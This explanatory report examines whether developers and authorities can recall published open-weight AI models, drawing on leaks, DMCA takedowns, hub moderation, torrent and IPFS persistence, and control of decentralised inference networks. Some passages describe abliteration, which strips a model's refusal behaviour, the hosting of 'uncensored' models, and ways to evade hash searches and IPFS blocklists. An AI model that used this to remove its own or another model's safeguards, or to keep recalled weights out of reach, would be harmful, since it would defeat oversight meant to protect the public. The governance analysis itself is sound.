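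The ruling is not final, and it covers only six songs and two versions of one model. The court rejected GEMA's further claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, partly because some took so many attempts to retrieve. In November 2025 the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. It held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures.

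The Munich judges decided only whether the weights contained other people's works. They left open whether Suno owns a copyright in the weights themselves, so the ruling gives a developer no new way to recall its own model. If other courts follow it, a songwriter could send notices against every upload of an open-weight model that had memorised one of their songs. The developer's licence would be no defence, since a developer can't license music it doesn't own. This might become the strongest legal ground for removing published weights, but it would apply whether or not the model is safe.

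### Leaks and withdrawals from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, and stole its source code and the weights of its image models. The files soon circulated by torrent. NovelAI could secure its repositories, but hobbyists were already blending the leaked weights into their own models. By their accounts, most anime-style models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ended up containing some of NovelAI's weights.

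Meta announced its LLaMA language model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face over uploaded copies, and to GitHub over llama-dl, a short program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub disabled the program, but other copies that users had converted to Hugging Face's own file format stayed on Hugging Face for years. By the summer, volunteers on the public Petals swarm were serving the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, to anyone who connected. Meta had changed its approach by then, and in July it published Llama 2 for commercial use.

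In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mistral had licensed the model only to its early customers, so it had about as good a claim to have the copy removed as any developer could have. Mensch instead commented on the upload, suggesting that the user consider crediting Mistral. The file stayed up, and other users built larger models from it.

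Microsoft's WizardLM-2 is the closest of these cases to a safety recall. Microsoft researchers published the model in April 2024 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache licence, so these copies were lawful. OpenRouter, the gateway, went on selling access to the largest version long after the withdrawal. No one has shown that the missing test would have revealed a serious problem, which may be why Microsoft did not push for the copies' removal.

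When a developer withdraws a model, the disruption to users can be brief. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working until their users pointed them to a mirror that volunteers put up on the same site.

In all these cases the weights had spread before the developer could act, and a strong copyright claim made little difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), reports that gpt-oss-120b, a popular release, was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The paper concludes that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies, but acknowledges that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it.

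### The Claude Code takedowns

The leaks that drew the most attention in 2026 involved code. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that code then on sale closely resembled material leaked from Mistral in May. A larger leak from Anthropic in the spring exposed the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but no model weights. It is the best-documented recent test of the takedown procedure.

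Anthropic published the code by mistake at the end of March, in an ordinary release of the tool. Jenkins reports that the leak contained 512,000 lines in a file of about 60 MB. A security researcher spotted it quickly, and GitHub users began copying it. Conditions for a takedown were nearly ideal because Anthropic had never licensed this code for copying, it knew of the leak almost at once, and GitHub is a large American host that cooperates.

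Late on Tuesday 31 March, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice naming one repository and nearly 100 of its forks (copies made by other users within GitHub). GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories. Jenkins counts 8,100 notices, but Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* describes only one. GitHub may disable every repository in a fork network of more than 100 if the sender swears that they reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most infringe, and Anthropic's notice contained such a statement.

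Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, called the wider takedown an accident. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports his explanation that the repository named in the notice belonged to the same network as Anthropic's own public repository for the tool, which the company invites people to copy. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to that one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others.

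Even the narrower request failed to contain the leak. Overnight, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and posted the result as Claw-Code. It collected 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month later. Its defenders say it contains none of Anthropic's code. Jenkins thinks a court might still treat it as an adaptation of the original, but nobody has tested that in court. The developer of the personal site wshoffner.dev says people had also archived the original code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices.

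The size of a large model's weights helps a developer trying to remove them, because they are harder to repost. Sixty megabytes fit almost anywhere, but these weights run to hundreds of gigabytes, and few free sites will host them. GitHub blocks ordinary files above 100 MB, so it mostly holds programs for fetching or running a model, like llama-dl. However, distillation is equivalent to the rewrite, since it produces a new model whose file contains none of the original weights.

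Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Critics of the DMCA object that sites remove material without evidence or a judge's approval, and some developers want complainants to pay a refundable deposit. A developer trying to recall a dangerous model would want the speed that comes from skipping those checks, but would have to accept that a broad request might also take down researchers' work and safer versions of the same model.

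### Removal under a hub's own rules

A hub can remove a model without a copyright claim because its users have agreed to its rules. Hugging Face's policy lets it delete content and close accounts. For models that its community flags as high risk, Hugging Face has also described milder steps, such as showing the model less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or making users accept conditions before they can download it. Unlike the DMCA, these rules let a hub consider how dangerous a model is, and they let anyone complain. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This helps accountability, but a report can also show people where to find a harmful model.

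Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal calculations, and that small changes to the weights can suppress it without retraining.

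Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, along with an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other users offered models they openly described as built for offensive hacking. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models of this kind in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others.

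The policy's wording may be part of the reason. Whether the policy covers a model depends on what the model was designed for, and an uploader can remove every safeguard without declaring any purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". GitHub similarly allows hacking tools in general because security researchers need them, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

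Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and handing the result to everyone. This seems the best argument for hubs to remove weights. Removal would do little against a skilled attacker but could put off people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. The argument is weaker if a permissionless network already serves the model, since users then don't need to download anything.

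Hugging Face's enforcement also looks weak where the harm is more obvious. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes an investigation in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

Malware is the easiest case for removal because no uploader can defend it, but even malware is removed late. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and stole passwords. Hugging Face removed it only after 244,000 downloads. In November the hub disabled five more models that carried a Windows trojan or other tampering. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one copy was still available on Ollama, another site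 that distributes models.

### Why altered copies escape a search

A hub can find exact copies of a file with little computation, whatever their names. It computes a hash of the recalled file, typically a string of 64 characters, and looks for the same string among the hashes of its other files. A case from 2025 shows how well this can work. The model-sharing site Civitai had banned models that imitate real people, many of them used to make sexual images. Users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model".

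404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* identified the models using a list of hashes that two University of Zurich researchers had saved. The people who had moved the models owned the lookup site that matched each hash to its new location. They needed the hashes too, because the models had disguised names and even people on their own side couldn't find them by name.

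The method fails as soon as somebody changes the file, because altering even one weight produces an unrelated hash. People who work with open models change them all the time, usually without meaning to hide anything. The most common change is compression, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, perhaps 16 instead of tens of thousands. This shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from 140 GB to around 40, and the compressed model behaves almost like the original. A week after the LLaMA leak, a programmer released software that compressed the model this way and ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Users of "miqu", which leaked in compressed form, expanded it into a full-sized file with yet another hash. Since Petals nodes also compress weights, an honest volunteer running a recalled model might hold nothing that matched the developer's file.

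Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, which can shift every weight slightly. People often save only the changes, in a small file called an adapter. The adapter contains none of the original weights, but anyone who has the original model can combine the two. University researchers used a related method in 2023 to respect Meta's licence when they released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. They published the difference between their weights and Meta's, and users added it to a copy of LLaMA. A hub could have deleted that file on request, but not the finished versions that users had assembled on their own computers.

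Merging combines two or more models of the same design, most simply by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.10 in the other, it becomes 0.20 in the merged model. This is how NovelAI's weights spread through many hobbyists' models. After several merges, it is hard to tell how much of the original model remains, or whether the part that prompted the recall is still there.

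A better search would compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuned and compressed models usually stay numerically close to their parent, so a hub could detect many of them. The computation looks manageable, since the November malware scan covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, including 226,310 in the most common format for compressed models, although it checked for tampering rather than similarity between models. Hugging Face also displays family trees of models, but it relies on uploaders to name the parent model, and anyone hiding a recalled model would leave that field blank.

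Casper and colleagues still list tracing modified models among the field's open problems. Even with a reliable method, the hub would have to decide what to do about each match. Fine-tuning might have removed the defect that led to the recall, left it in place, or made it worse, and the hub would have to test the model to find out.

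## Removing copies that spread by torrent

Meta's takedown notices could not stop people from downloading the leaked LLaMA weights through the original torrent link, because BitTorrent let them download the file from one another, with no company in between. Film and music companies have spent most of the time since BitTorrent's release in 2001 trying to remove their work from it. Their experience is the best available guide to what an enforcer can do once strangers hold the copies.

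### How BitTorrent works

To share a file, a person runs a program that cuts it into pieces and computes a hash of each piece. The program puts these hashes in a small torrent file, along with the shared file's name and size. A hash of that information, called the info hash, identifies the torrent.

Everyone downloading or sharing a torrent belongs to its swarm. A newcomer collects different pieces from different members and passes them on while waiting for the rest. A member with a complete copy is called a seed, so anyone who finishes downloading becomes one until they leave. Each member's software checks every piece it receives against a hash and discards any that don't match, so an enforcer can't spoil the file by sending out damaged pieces.

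Newcomers first have to find the swarm. They can ask a tracker, a server that lists the members' addresses, or use a distributed hash table like the one in Petals. With the table, "each peer becomes a tracker" (Loewenstern and Norberg, *DHT Protocol*, 2008). Every participating computer picks a random 160-bit number, the same length as a torrent's info hash. The computers whose numbers are closest to the info hash store the addresses of that torrent's swarm. A newcomer asks the closest computers it knows about, and they reply with either swarm addresses or contacts that are closer still. When it can find no closer computer, it leaves its own address with the closest ones so that later newcomers can find it.

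Because of this table, a link to a torrent can be short. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) specifies the magnet link, whose only mandatory part is the info hash, usually written as 40 characters. The downloader's software gets everything else from the swarm.

### What an enforcer can reach

Most people find torrents through index sites such as The Pirate Bay. A court with jurisdiction over a site's operator can order the site closed, but this does not remove the files, and anyone who saved a magnet link can post it elsewhere.

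Closing a public tracker achieves little, since the swarm can fall back on the distributed hash table. Private trackers are more vulnerable because they admit only members and record how much each one uploads, and a shutdown erases those records. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the records on a blockchain and using a distributed hash table whenever the tracker is down. In the paper's prototype, this added less than 5% to transfer times with typical piece sizes. If private communities adopted it, enforcers would lose one of their better targets.

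The distributed table has no operator to sue. An enforcer could fill the part of the table around one info hash with its own machines and have them withhold the addresses of the swarm's members. But members already in the swarm also exchange addresses directly. Internet providers are easier to reach, and courts in several dozen countries have had them block pirate sites. A subscriber can get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company's computers.

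An enforcer can trace some uploaders because the members of a swarm must see one another's IP addresses to share files. Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009), in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, collected 98% of the addresses in the swarms they followed, which had 29 million users in total. An enforcer can do the same and then ask each internet provider for the subscriber's name, although a VPN user's address leads only to the VPN company. The best time to act is at the start, when only the first uploader has a complete copy. Uploading a 500 GB model at 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours, so an enforcer who found a lone uploader within that time could stop the torrent before anyone else had the whole model.

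### IPFS and its shared blocklist

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a newer network for storing and sharing files that also identifies each file by a hash and uses a distributed table to record which nodes hold it. People who haven't installed the software can fetch files through gateways, which are websites that retrieve them from the network.

Protocol Labs, the company that contributes most to IPFS, has kept a public list of harmful or infringing files since 2021. The list contains only hashes of the files' identifiers, so it doesn't show readers where to find the material. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024) found more than 410,000 entries, most of them for copyright. In half the cases they could time, Protocol Labs listed a file within a day of receiving a complaint. But on average, files had been circulating for 713 days before they were listed.

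Sokoto and colleagues also tested whether gateways blocked the files on the list, by requesting a daily sample of 5,000 of them throughout January 2024. Protocol Labs' own gateways blocked nearly all of the files, while those of large content-delivery companies blocked about 18%. Even where gateways did block files, the blocks were easy to evade, because IPFS accepts dozens of hash functions. When the researchers added the same files again under a different function, the files received new identifiers and got past 56 of the 57 gateways tested. An uploader can therefore evade the list on IPFS without changing a model's weights, which would be necessary to escape a hash search on a model hub.

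Nodes hardly filter content. Kubo, a widely used node program, has no blocklist active by default, and operators decide what to block, according to its documentation. A recall notice on the shared list would therefore stop some people from fetching a model through a website, but it would not delete any copies.

IPFS's concentration on large commercial clouds would help an enforcer more than the list does, because cloud companies can disconnect a customer. *An Alternative to Crawlers* (Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda et al., 2026) reports an average of only 8,166 nodes running the IPFS directory in April 2026, many of them on servers rented from companies such as Hetzner and Amazon. *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (Matter and Tran, 2025) found that both nodes and the people who supply files had become concentrated on large public clouds. But while Sokoto and colleagues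 found that two nodes held over 60% of the listed files, fewer than 0.1% of the files were on only one node, so disconnecting the two biggest hosts would have left other copies of almost all of them.

### What site closures and blocking did to piracy

Economists have studied several campaigns against pirate sites, but they mostly measured how often people visited such sites or paid for films, not how many copies remained.

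The US government's closure of Megaupload in January 2012 comes closest to a mass removal of copies. Megaupload stored users' files on its own servers, and within four days 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) had gone offline. Danaher and Smith's *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014) compared 12 countries, where the share of internet users who used Megaupload ranged from under 2% in the United States to nearly 17% in Spain. After the closure, digital film sales and rentals grew more where Megaupload had been more popular. The paper estimates that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the following 18 weeks.

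Police got a weaker result from closing kino.to, a German streaming site, in June 2011. The site held 79% of its market, but it only linked to films stored elsewhere, so the films stayed online. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared the browsing records of 5,000 people in Germany with those of 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain. Visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5% overall, and by about 27% among people who had used kino.to. The drop was short-lived (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, 2015). Within six months, the market was split about equally between one existing rival, one new site and a group of 17 smaller sites, which would make the next closure harder.

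News coverage of the raid seems to have brought pirate sites some new visitors. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Some of these readers may already have been curious about piracy. Still, a government that announces the recall of a dangerous model should expect some people to learn from the announcement that the model exists and is worth finding.

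*From Bootleg to Binge*, a more recent working paper that followed 2,557 internet users, reports a similar shift in Brazil. After federal police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited pirate site, in November 2015, the site's former users made 20% more visits to other pirate streaming sites and 6% more to Netflix.

Blocking works better when it covers many sites at once. When British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users went to other pirate sites or to VPNs, and *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in legal viewing. After providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7–12%, according to the journal version (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* estimates that the 2014 blocks reduced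 piracy by 22% among affected users and 16% among all users. Danaher and colleagues favour the explanation that people know where to go when one site is blocked, but have to search for a replacement and learn how to use it when 53 are.

The Carnegie Mellon group behind the British study receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, though Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) state in an early version that the association had no control over the work. An independent result would carry more weight. A 2023 study, described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, found that blocking reduced internet traffic but barely helped legal services. A 2024 follow-up to the British work again found a rise in legal viewing. But as TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes, the research covers only a few months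 after each block, and some users may have returned to pirate sites later.

### How long torrents last

Many torrents fail without any enforcement. Kaune and colleagues followed all 46,227 torrents that appeared on the index site Mininova over 38 days from December 2008. Within a month, 38% of them had lost every seed (a user sharing a complete copy). Three-quarters of seeds in a related sample stayed online for less than four hours, because most people leave once they have what they want. When the last seed left, the remaining downloaders could piece together a full copy in only 14% of cases.

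But the seeds returned in 64% of the torrents that had lost them. Kaune and colleagues think this is because many BitTorrent programs automatically rejoin old swarms when they start. A typical gap lasted 43 hours, and the file was then available for about 13. An enforcer who checked during a gap would wrongly conclude that the copies were gone, when they were still on computers that were switched off.

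People also restore whole collections that enforcers have removed. After enforcers took down Z-Library, a large site for pirated books, a group called Anna's Archive announced that it had moved the contents to IPFS, which it could do because somebody had kept a copy.

### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy of a recalled model, and an enforcer has a 99% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. On average, ten copies survive. The chance of removing all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. For a 95% chance of total removal, the enforcer would have to cut each copy's chance of survival to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

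The result depends heavily on the assumption that copies are removed independently. If ten hosting companies held 100 copies each, and each company had a 99% chance of deleting its whole batch, the average number of survivors would still be ten, but the chance of removing everything would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. This is why the concentration of IPFS nodes in a few clouds matters. But a single holder who is determined to keep the file and able to hide it brings the chance of total removal close to zero, however well everyone else complies.

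People also make new copies while the enforcer is removing old ones. Let N(t) be the number of copies in week t, d the share removed each week, and r the number of new copies made per surviving copy. Then:

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 − d)(1 + r)

If the enforcer removes half the copies every week (d = 0.5) and each survivor leads to 1.2 new ones (r = 1.2), the number of copies grows by 10% a week, since 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1. If r is 0.5, the number shrinks by a quarter each week, and 1,000 copies fall below one after about 25 weeks. These figures are averages, so the model may still survive at that point. An average of 0.75 copies allows up to a 75% chance that at least one remains. That chance is guaranteed to be below 5% only after 35 weeks.

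The number of copies grows when r, the number of new copies made per surviving copy each week, is greater than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction removed each week. An enforcer who removes half the copies each week can prevent growth if each surviving copy produces no more than one new copy, and one who removes 90% can prevent it at up to nine. A holder who needs 11 hours to send 500 GB could send it 15 times in a week, so bandwidth would not prevent even the higher rate. In practice, r is limited by how many people want the file.

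The formula assumes that d and r stay constant and that all copies are equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Copying is probably fastest in the first days, when the model is in the news, and slows as interest fades. Removal probably gets harder over time, because enforcers find the careless holders first, leaving those who hide their copies or keep them offline. Starting quickly therefore helps an enforcer more than the formula implies, and removing the last few copies takes longer.

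### How far weights resemble films and music

Model weights are much larger than most of what people share by torrent. *MagnetDB* (Seidenberger, Pursell and Maiti, 2025) catalogued 28.6 million torrents found through the distributed hash table between 2018 and 2024. They totalled 82.87 petabytes, or about 2.9 GB per torrent, so a 500 GB model is roughly 170 times the average size. Fewer people will have the disk space to keep seeding a model that large. Large models can still be shared this way, though. The catalogue includes 40 single files of a terabyte or more, and a 70-billion-weight model compressed to 40 GB would download in under an hour at 100 megabits per second.

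Running a large model takes expensive hardware, unlike playing a film, so many of the people who download one will never be able to use it. This helps an enforcer who wants to stop public services from running the model, because far fewer people can offer such a service than hold a copy. It helps less with removing copies, because someone who can't run the model can still share it.

The comparison is less encouraging on how many people one copy can serve. BitTorrent users each need their own copy of a film to watch it, but a single operator can answer requests from thousands of people who never download the weights. In this respect a permissionless network is more like the streaming site kino.to, and most of kino.to's users moved to another site after it was shut down.

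Removal also depends on demand. Blocking in Britain succeeded partly because film pirates switched to Netflix. Most users of a recalled model could likewise switch to another model, but anyone who wanted it for the ability that led to the recall would have no legal substitute, and so more reason to keep looking. Interest in ordinary models should fade faster than interest in films because better models come out every few months, and as users move on, fewer people will seed the old files. Seidenberger and colleagues found that for most release years, torrents covered less than 5% of the films and programmes listed on the film database IMDb, since people mainly share what is popular. An obscure model recalled for a bug might therefore disappear from BitTorrent without intervention, but a notorious one probably would not.

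The value of a partial success depends on why the model was recalled. A film studio gains from a 16% fall in piracy even if every film is still available somewhere. Recalling a model that gives bad medical advice is similar, because fewer users means fewer people harmed. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, a fall in casual use achieves much less, because the people most likely to misuse it are also the most likely to keep searching for a copy.

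## Stopping a blockchain network from serving a model

To serve a model, a token-paid network needs a copy of the weights, a record of who is taking part, a way to send them requests, and a reason for them to leave their machines on. Many of these networks keep part of this system on a blockchain. Several blockchains have stopped within hours of an emergency, and at least one AI network has dropped models by vote, despite blockchains' reputation for being impossible to change or switch off.

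### What a blockchain makes permanent

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies kept on many computers. The computers add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. If someone altered an old entry, that block's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next block, and the other computers would reject the change. This property, called immutability, protects the ledger's history as long as most of the computers follow the same rules.

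Inference networks write only small items to the ledger, such as operators' registrations and deposits, scores for their work, payments and hashes. Model weights are far too large to include, because every computer with a full copy of the ledger would have to store them. Participants in one network, Gonka, vote on which models it pays for, and in September 2026 they added Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. The model's ledger entry, which Gonka's *Announcements* (2026) reproduces, gives its address on Hugging Face, the hash of one exact version, the memory it needs (560 GB) and some settings for running it, checking the work and paying for it. Operators download the weights themselves and keep them on ordinary disks.

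A blockchain may permanently record that an operator ran a model, but the operator can still delete the model file and stop serving it. Programs that run on the blockchain itself are much harder to stop, because every computer that keeps the ledger also runs them. The US Treasury faced this problem when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Large language models can't practically run this way, because thousands of computers would have to repeat every calculation.

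### The case that nobody can order a removal

The investor-research firm Delphi Digital (2026) presents a strong version of the advocates' case. In its scenario, Z.ai releases GLM-6, an open-weight model as good as Anthropic's best, and the US government forbids American companies to serve or use it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft comply, OpenRouter delists the model, GitHub deletes every trace of it, and Hugging Face eventually complies too. By then thousands of copies exist, and people serve them on networks where "no central authority exists to issue actions against". Delphi Digital calls this outcome inevitable but does not claim that it would be good if the model were dangerous. The article's author owns tokens in some of the projects it covers.

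The history of torrents supports the claim that copies would survive. Whether anyone could stop a network from serving them depends on how the network is built. In its own survey of the field, Delphi Digital warns investors that many projects call themselves decentralised because they have a token, while the product itself is centralised. This gives reason to doubt that all of these networks would be hard to stop.

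A few projects are permissionless. Contributors affiliated with Jack Dorsey's company Block built MeshLLM, which has no token and no central servers. Its nodes find one another through an open messaging protocol. On AntSeed, sellers can list their services in a BitTorrent-style directory without anyone's approval.

These designs are also getting faster. A project called c0mpute split the 744-billion-weight GLM-5.2 across seven workstation graphics cards in six US states and generated about 30 tokens per second, compared with roughly one for Petals in 2022. Much of the field's gain comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so several tokens require only one slow trip across the internet. Delphi Digital considers the approach unproven at scale, and c0mpute's code was only days old when Delphi wrote about it.

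An authority that wanted a model removed from MeshLLM would have only the individual operators to write to. But the networks that best fit the advocates' description seem to carry little traffic. Even Dolphin, a token-paid network for uncensored models, had generated only about 3.2 billion tokens in total by its own count, equal to about half an hour of Chutes' traffic on its record day.

### Who decides what runs on Chutes

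Chutes assumes that its miners are anonymous and may cheat, so it checks almost everything they do. Chutes' *Security/Integrity* presents these checks as protection for customers, but most of them would also work to stop the network from serving a model.

Chutes' first point of control is the software image it builds for each model. Its build service hashes the files and code inside the image and signs the result with Chutes' key. If Chutes stopped building and approving images for a model, nobody could deploy it on the network in the normal way.

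The next control is over the version of the model. The program for each model specifies an exact revision on Hugging Face, identified by a hash. At any time, the validator can ask a node for the hash of a random slice of its model files and compare it with the correct hash. Almost any slice would reveal a different model, but a small edit is harder to catch. If only 1% of a file differs, one random check has about a 1% chance of landing on the change, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 checks. After a recall, though, the validator would know which parts the developer had corrected and could check those first.

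These slices come from the disk, so a dishonest miner could keep the right files there and load another model into memory. Chutes has a second tool for this, which gives each token a hash tied to the model's name and revision. Chutes claims this makes substitution impossible. Delphi Digital is less convinced, because the evidence for the method comes from a single source and nobody has audited it. If the tool doesn't work, a miner could in principle keep answering with a recalled version while claiming to run its replacement.

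A node also needs the validator's permission to start. For each launch, the validator issues a single-use pass, compares the node's hashes with those from the build, and only then sends the encryption key the node needs to receive requests. Once the model is running, its server accepts only calls the validator has signed. A customer whom Chutes cuts off therefore can't send requests straight to the miner, which is possible in other designs.

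If a node fails a check or doesn't respond, the validator removes it from the network immediately. The validator also decides which versions of an image are valid, and the miner's software won't run any other. Chutes introduced this rule to stop attackers from making nodes go back to old software with known flaws, but it would work just as well for withdrawing a defective model.

Chutes has even more control over nodes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These machines run only images signed with Chutes' key, and their system disk stays locked until a hardware check shows that the software is unchanged. Chutes couldn't stop a miner from wiping the machine, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and setting up an ordinary server, but the miner would lose Chutes' customers and token rewards.

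A company that a court can find has the power to delist models on Chutes. Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 1 November, names the operator as Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation. The company may retire any model at any time, restrict one after a report of abuse, or make one unavailable in particular countries. It may also disable a user's published deployment if it reasonably believes that the deployment breaks the law or poses a risk to any person. The terms bar uses that American export law prohibits, so the company would be the obvious recipient of an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

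Part of Chutes' catalogue may not run on the permissionless network. Under the November terms, outside companies may use their own servers, some of them in Asia, to serve any model without a TEE label. They may also require Chutes to drop a model with little or no notice. A recall of one of these models would have to cover the company serving it as well as Chutes.

Neither document mentions Chutes withdrawing a model because it was dangerous or because an authority demanded it, so it is unclear whether this has ever happened. The company is enthusiastic about a federation that could move a restricted model to another country, which suggests that it might comply with an order without wanting the recall to succeed elsewhere.

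### Removing a model by vote on Gonka

Gonka has no single company in Chutes' position. Its node operators, called hosts, prove in regular tests how much computing power they have, and the results determine their token rewards and votes. The network has dropped models at least twice. It originally ran only Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC*, a vote later retired that model, and MiniMax-M2.7 replaced it as the base model. A Gonka guide said hosts still running Qwen3-235B had to switch.

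In September 2026 the hosts voted to add GLM-5.3-Flash and drop Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2, with 309,308 votes in favour, none against and 3,168 abstentions. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either dropped model was unsafe. The vote removed both models from the list of those that earn hosts voting power and rewards, but left them in the catalogue of models for inference. A host could therefore still serve Kimi-K2.6, but without earning reward weight for it. The guide for MiniMax hosts describes Kimi-K2.6 as currently unavailable, which may mean that hosts stopped serving it once it no longer earned rewards, but the guide has no clear date.

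A recall by vote would be slower than an order to a company. Gonka's *Voting on Proposals* gives the normal voting period as 48 hours. An expedited vote takes 12 hours and needs two-thirds support instead of a simple majority. Anyone can submit a proposal by depositing 500 Gonka tokens, or 1,000 for an expedited one. Holders of at least a quarter of all voting power must vote, and a proposal fails if more than 33.4% of the votes cast are vetoes.

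Turnout may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Between August and early October 2026, three proposals failed because too few hosts took part, although no votes were cast against them. One, a software update combined with payments to contributors, drew about 6% of the voting power. It passed when its supporters resubmitted it, four days after the first vote opened. A dangerous model would presumably attract more attention than a software update, but a recall that needed a second attempt could take most of a week.

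Gonka gives extra voting weight to its three founding nodes, known as guardians, which also act as a fallback when the network checks hosts' computing power. In August, while voting on a security proposal was still under way, the network announced that it expected the guardians to support it. Anyone seeking a recall would do well to approach the guardians first, although it is unclear how much extra weight they have.

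Until a vote passes, Gonka's rules discourage hosts from abandoning a model on their own. For each approved model it doesn't run, a host can delegate its say in checking that model's hosts to one that does, which transfers about 5% of its weight in the network. If it explicitly refuses to delegate, it loses about 10%, and if it does nothing, it may lose 15%. These penalties are meant to stop a small group from gaining control over the testing of a new model, but they would also apply to a host that stopped serving a model because it believed the model was dangerous.

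Gonka can replace its own software much more easily than its models. Hosts' machines automatically download approved versions of the component that handles requests, and check each file's hash against the chain. When a September vote withdrew two old versions, gateways that used them had to move to a newer one. Hosts currently choose which models to deploy, but Gonka's developers could perhaps build a similar system that unloads a recalled model from every cooperating machine after a vote. A host determined to keep the model could still alter the software on its own computer.

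### Starving a model of tokens

Most operators on these networks work for tokens, so whoever controls the rewards can make a model unprofitable to serve without having access to the operators' machines. On Bittensor, validators score the miners in each subnet, and the chain weights each validator's scores by the number of tokens staked on that validator. For each miner, the chain finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the staked tokens support, and lowers any score above it to that level.

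Suppose three validators have 60%, 30% and 10% of the tokens behind them. If the largest gives a score of zero to every miner who serves a recalled model, those miners earn nothing, whatever scores the other two give. If only the two smaller validators give zero, the miners still earn. Validators score miners, not models, so they also have to know what each miner is running. Chutes' validator knows this because it authorises every launch.

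A modest cut in pay may be enough to make an operator drop a model, since the same hardware can run another one. Suppose two models each bring in $1 an hour from users and $2 in tokens, so an operator has no reason to prefer either. If the recalled model no longer brings in tokens, the operator earns $1 an hour from serving it and $3 from serving the other. Users of the recalled model would have to pay three times as much to make up the difference.

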